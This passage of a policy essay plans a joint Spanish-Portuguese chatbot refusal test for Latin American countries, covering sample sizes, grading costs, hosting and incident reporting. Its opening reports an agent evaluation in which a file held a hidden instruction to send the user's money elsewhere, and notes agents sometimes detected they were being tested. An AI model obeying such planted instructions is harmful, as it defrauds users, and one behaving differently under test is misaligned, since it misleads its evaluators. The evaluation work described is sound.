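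The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in nine languages of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and separate cybersecurity tests. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else.

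The members had to translate 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools into each language. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Agents sometimes detected that they were in a simulation, which may have changed how they behaved.

The two agents passed only about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. On harmless tasks, an agent could fail because it couldn't use the tools, so these figures partly measure competence. The two automated judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of almost 8 points either way. A region new to joint testing should probably wait to test agents until it has completed at least one test of ordinary chatbot answers.

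### A Spanish-Portuguese test

Suppose Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay want to know whether chatbots refuse harmful requests as reliably in Spanish and Portuguese as in English. They choose four topics: bank scams, identity theft, false voting instructions and the exposure of private information. (MiJaBench already covers hateful requests in Portuguese.)

The number of prompts depends on how small a difference the countries want to detect. If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, the 95% margin of error is:

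margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that refuses 90% of 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way. A comparison between two languages is less precise because each result has its own margin. If the model's true refusal rates were 90% in Spanish and 85% in Portuguese, a test with 500 prompts in each would miss the difference about a third of the time.

Testers usually aim for 80% power, which means that they would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. The number of prompts needed in each language is:

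n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 90% and 85%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 prompts per language. To detect a difference of 3 points instead of 5, the countries would need almost 1,800. The guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, where possible. The guide doesn't cover refusal tests, but the same calculation works for them.

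The Network's full set of 699 prompts was about the right size for comparing languages overall but too small for comparing single topics closely, because a rate of 90% on 100 prompts has a margin of error of almost 6 points. The four countries would face the same limit with 170 prompts per topic. They could report an overall gap between Spanish and Portuguese with some confidence, but would have to treat a gap on bank scams alone as a reason to run a larger test.

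Three languages and four models would produce 680 × 3 × 4 = 8,160 responses. If two people grade each response, at an assumed three minutes each, the grading takes 816 hours. Four graders per language could finish in under two weeks of full-time work. The countries should also add perhaps 100 harmless prompts per language to catch models that refuse too much. Grading the responses to those would take another 120 hours.

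An automated judge would be much cheaper, but its mistakes could create a false difference between languages. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 10% of requests in both Spanish and Portuguese. If the judge catches all of them in Spanish but only half in Portuguese, the model will seem to refuse 90% of requests in Spanish and 95% in Portuguese. That error is as large as the difference the countries want to find, and the judge's error rates varied at least this much between languages in the Network's exercise.

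A compromise is to let a model judge every response and have people check a sample. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual graders check 3,000 responses, 5% of the total. In the regional test, 5% would be only 136 responses per language, so an error rate of 10% would be accurate only to within about 5 points. Checking 20% would halve that margin and take about 163 hours. For a first test, though, people should probably grade everything, so that the countries know how far they can trust the model's judgments next time.

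The prompts also need adapting. A Brazilian scam might use Pix, the country's instant payment system, and ask for a CPF, the Brazilian tax number. A literal Spanish translation would confuse a Colombian, and the model might misinterpret it, so the Spanish version should name a Colombian payment app and identity card. If each prompt takes 20 minutes to adapt and check, two more versions of 680 prompts would take about 450 hours.

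Grading and adapting would take about 1,400 hours in total, or four-fifths of a working year. This would cost about 49,000 euros at the 60,000 euros per evaluator assumed for the Ibero-American AI Alliance. Two engineers for three months would bring the total to roughly 80,000 euros, plus small sums for computing and writing the original prompts. One full contribution to the Alliance could pay for several such tests.

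The countries should write down their analysis plan before they start. Comparing every pair of languages for each of four models gives twelve comparisons. Even if no real differences existed, the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of 0.6 false positives across the twelve. They could reduce this risk by naming one or two main comparisons in advance and treating the other results as findings to check in later tests.

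### Who should run the models?

Joint tests can leave some members with little control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of the Network's three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya graded Kiswahili responses in the second exercise and wrote new fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either.

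Canada had a similar role, so Kenya's relative poverty alone does not explain the division of work, which both countries may have preferred. Still, a country that only grades answers learns little about how to repeat the test alone. This matters because a group of countries cannot count on being invited to another Network exercise. Adan and colleagues found none published after the one in July 2025.

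They suggest that every participant should lead part of the test, have direct access to the models, and be free to publish separately and reuse the material. These conditions would be fairly easy to meet in the Spanish-Portuguese test. Each of the four countries could lead one topic and run some of the models, and a second country could repeat a few runs to catch software problems like Singapore's.

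The participants don't need national institutes either. For the Network's second exercise, Australia used researchers from the national science agency's data unit, the non-profit Gradient Institute, two companies and a university (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Brazil could similarly rely on the Federal University of Goiás, Colombia on the Universidad de los Andes, and Chile on CENIA.

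### What a dangerous-capability test would add

The table compares the worked example with what many dangerous-capability evaluations require.

| Component | First Spanish-Portuguese test | Many dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two engineers and about a dozen graders | Also specialists in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry |
| Test material | 680 prompts per language | Hazardous or secret tasks, kept in secure storage |
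| Computing power | A GPU server or a cloud account | Sealed-off machines, often for long runs |
| Access to models | Public versions | Early versions, weaker safeguards or access to a model's internals |
| Mandate | Not needed to run the test, but needed to order a correction | Authority to act quickly on a serious finding |
| Recurring budget | Not needed for one test, but needed to repeat it | Needed from the start to keep specialists and facilities |

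Access makes the biggest difference. In the refusal test, the testers want to measure the safeguards, so the public version is the right one to test. Testing what a model knows about pathogens may require the developer to switch the safeguards off. Even then, sending questions and reading answers is often not enough for a rigorous audit, as Adan and colleagues point out.

Secure facilities are still a problem even for experienced evaluators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research topic. The four countries could therefore complete the Spanish-Portuguese test successfully and still be far from ready to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. But they would have people who can write a protocol, keep good logs and recognise when an automated judge is wrong.

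### What could stop it?

A new government may drop the test before the results arrive, a risk Levy Daniel saw in the region's other agreements. If each of four governments had a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year, there would be only a 41% chance that all four remained after a year, so a test that needs every member is fragile. The countries could protect it by having universities hold the money and material, and by recruiting Spanish-speaking graders in at least two countries. Portuguese would remain a weak point, because only Brazil could supply large numbers of graders who speak Brazilian Portuguese.

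A single test is also short enough that four countries could probably finish it within a year, before many governments had changed. Repeating it every year would be harder.

Disagreement over regulation is another obstacle, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Brazil's government has favoured AI rules, while Argentina's wants few and stayed out of the Ibero-American AI Alliance. Countries can count how often a chatbot helps with a bank scam without agreeing on what the law should require. Brazil might use the results to draft a rule, and Argentina might publish them to help buyers choose a safer product.

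The Network's members also disagree about regulation. The United States and the European Union both belonged to it during the first two exercises, despite very different approaches. But the United States did not take part in the third, so shared technical interests do not guarantee that every member keeps taking part. Argentina's researchers could perhaps join a regional test even if their government did not.

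Developers have no general duty to help. For the worked example, the countries could test open-weight models without asking anyone. Testing closed chatbots is riskier because a company may notice hundreds of requests for scam messages and suspend the account. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models can lose access or face legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to punish evaluators who act in good faith.

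The countries could write to each developer before the test and ask for such a promise. A company might well agree, since the requests would not involve its secrets. If it refused, the countries could test two more open-weight models instead, though this would leave out some of the chatbots that people in the region use most. A national law requiring access for approved testers could solve the problem more reliably.

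The region also has no obvious host. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 research project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues asked experts on Latin America which institution should lead regional AI governance. Most answers were split between ECLAC and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Interviewees also mentioned the Organization of American States but doubted that it could overcome its members' ideological divisions and lack of resources.

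The general survey had only 17 respondents, and the percentages for Latin America suggest that only nine people answered those questions. Still, their disagreement fits the region's record of overlapping declarations and working groups. ECLAC has the advantage of already serving as eLAC's secretariat, while Mercosur leaves out much of the region.

One test can go ahead before the countries settle on a permanent host. The Network has no large shared laboratory, and Singapore led the multilingual exercise from its own institute. A Latin American university could lead for a year and then hand the files to another. Brazil's proposed AI institute could take over if it opens. A permanent host would matter once the countries wanted to employ staff together, store secret test questions or negotiate with developers.

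### Should the region start with an institute or with incident reports?

Levy Daniel supports her proposal for regional AI safety institutes by citing Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for her work on AI ethics, and suggests building on the region's existing summits and declarations. An institute would also give governments more than a common political position to bring to the Network.

The case for pooling scarce staff is strong, because four countries that each hired one evaluator would have four people working alone instead of a small team. But a shared institute needs a host, a budget and some agreement about its mission, and the region has not yet secured any of these for testing. Governments could also spend years negotiating the institute's statutes without testing any models.

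Ebner and colleagues propose starting with non-binding agreements on what to call different AI risks and a common system for reporting incidents. Their respondents considered these, along with training and other capacity-building, the most feasible areas for cooperation, and sharing computing resources and details of advanced models the least feasible. More than half of the respondents on Latin America rated the chance of meaningful convergence on AI standards within two or three years at 2 out of 5.

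Incident reporting would be useful and cheap. If banks in Chile and Peru both reported that fraudsters were using the same chatbot to imitate customer service messages, investigators in Colombia could look for the same pattern, and testers could turn the reports into new prompts. These prompts could cover tricks that criminals already use but that researchers might miss if they designed the test alone.

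But reports cannot replace a test. If Brazil records 40 incidents and Paraguay four, the gap may only reflect Brazil's larger population or a better reporting system. A falling number of reports could mean a model has become safer, or people have stopped reporting. Testers who give a model the same 680 prompts before and after an update can measure the change directly.

Shared risk terms would help graders judge answers more consistently. Graders in the Network's exercise struggled to decide when a factual description of a crime became help with committing it. If Chile and Brazil drew that line in different places, a difference between the Spanish and Portuguese results might reflect their graders rather than the model. A common definition of "harmful help", with twenty or so worked examples, would be useful for both an incident database and a joint test.

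The two proposals therefore fit together fairly well, with a small test as a step between them. Countries could spend six months agreeing on terms and collecting incidents, use both to write the prompts, and then run the test on public models. None of this requires countries to share model details or large computers, which Ebner and colleagues' respondents considered unrealistic. If the countries managed to repeat the test the following year, they would have a much better case for a permanent institute and would know which members do the work.

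### Would work on catastrophic risks displace present harms?

Some critics would object to spending any of this money on testing for dangerous capabilities. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, for example, argue that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and funding away from people whom AI already harms. The objection carries particular weight in Latin America, where most public debate about AI concerns discrimination, jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign companies. A government with money for five evaluators would have to take it seriously, because hiring two pathogen specialists would leave only three people to test the chatbots in its hospitals.

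The conflict is weaker for a first joint test. Bank scams and leaked private data are present harms, and the people who learn to measure them gain skills they could later use on more dangerous subjects. Testing in Spanish, Portuguese and eventually Guaraní also matters for both present harms and those more dangerous subjects. If a safeguard fails in Guaraní, it could expose a user to fraud today and let a more capable model help someone make a weapon later.

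People outside rich countries also worry about severe risks. Some of the Latin American experts Ebner and colleagues interviewed worried about armed groups using AI, and one thought its potential to help create new illicit drugs was badly underrated. Their idea of catastrophic risk also includes large-scale disinformation and economic disruption, which many critics of catastrophe talk would consider present problems.

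That reply does not remove the trade-off over specialists and secure facilities. Like the Nordic and Baltic countries, the region should probably spend most of its own money on tests in local languages. For biological and advanced cyber risks, it could rely mainly on results from Britain and other experienced testers, and employ one or two people who understand those results well enough to advise governments. The plan's weakness is that other countries may keep their most worrying findings secret.
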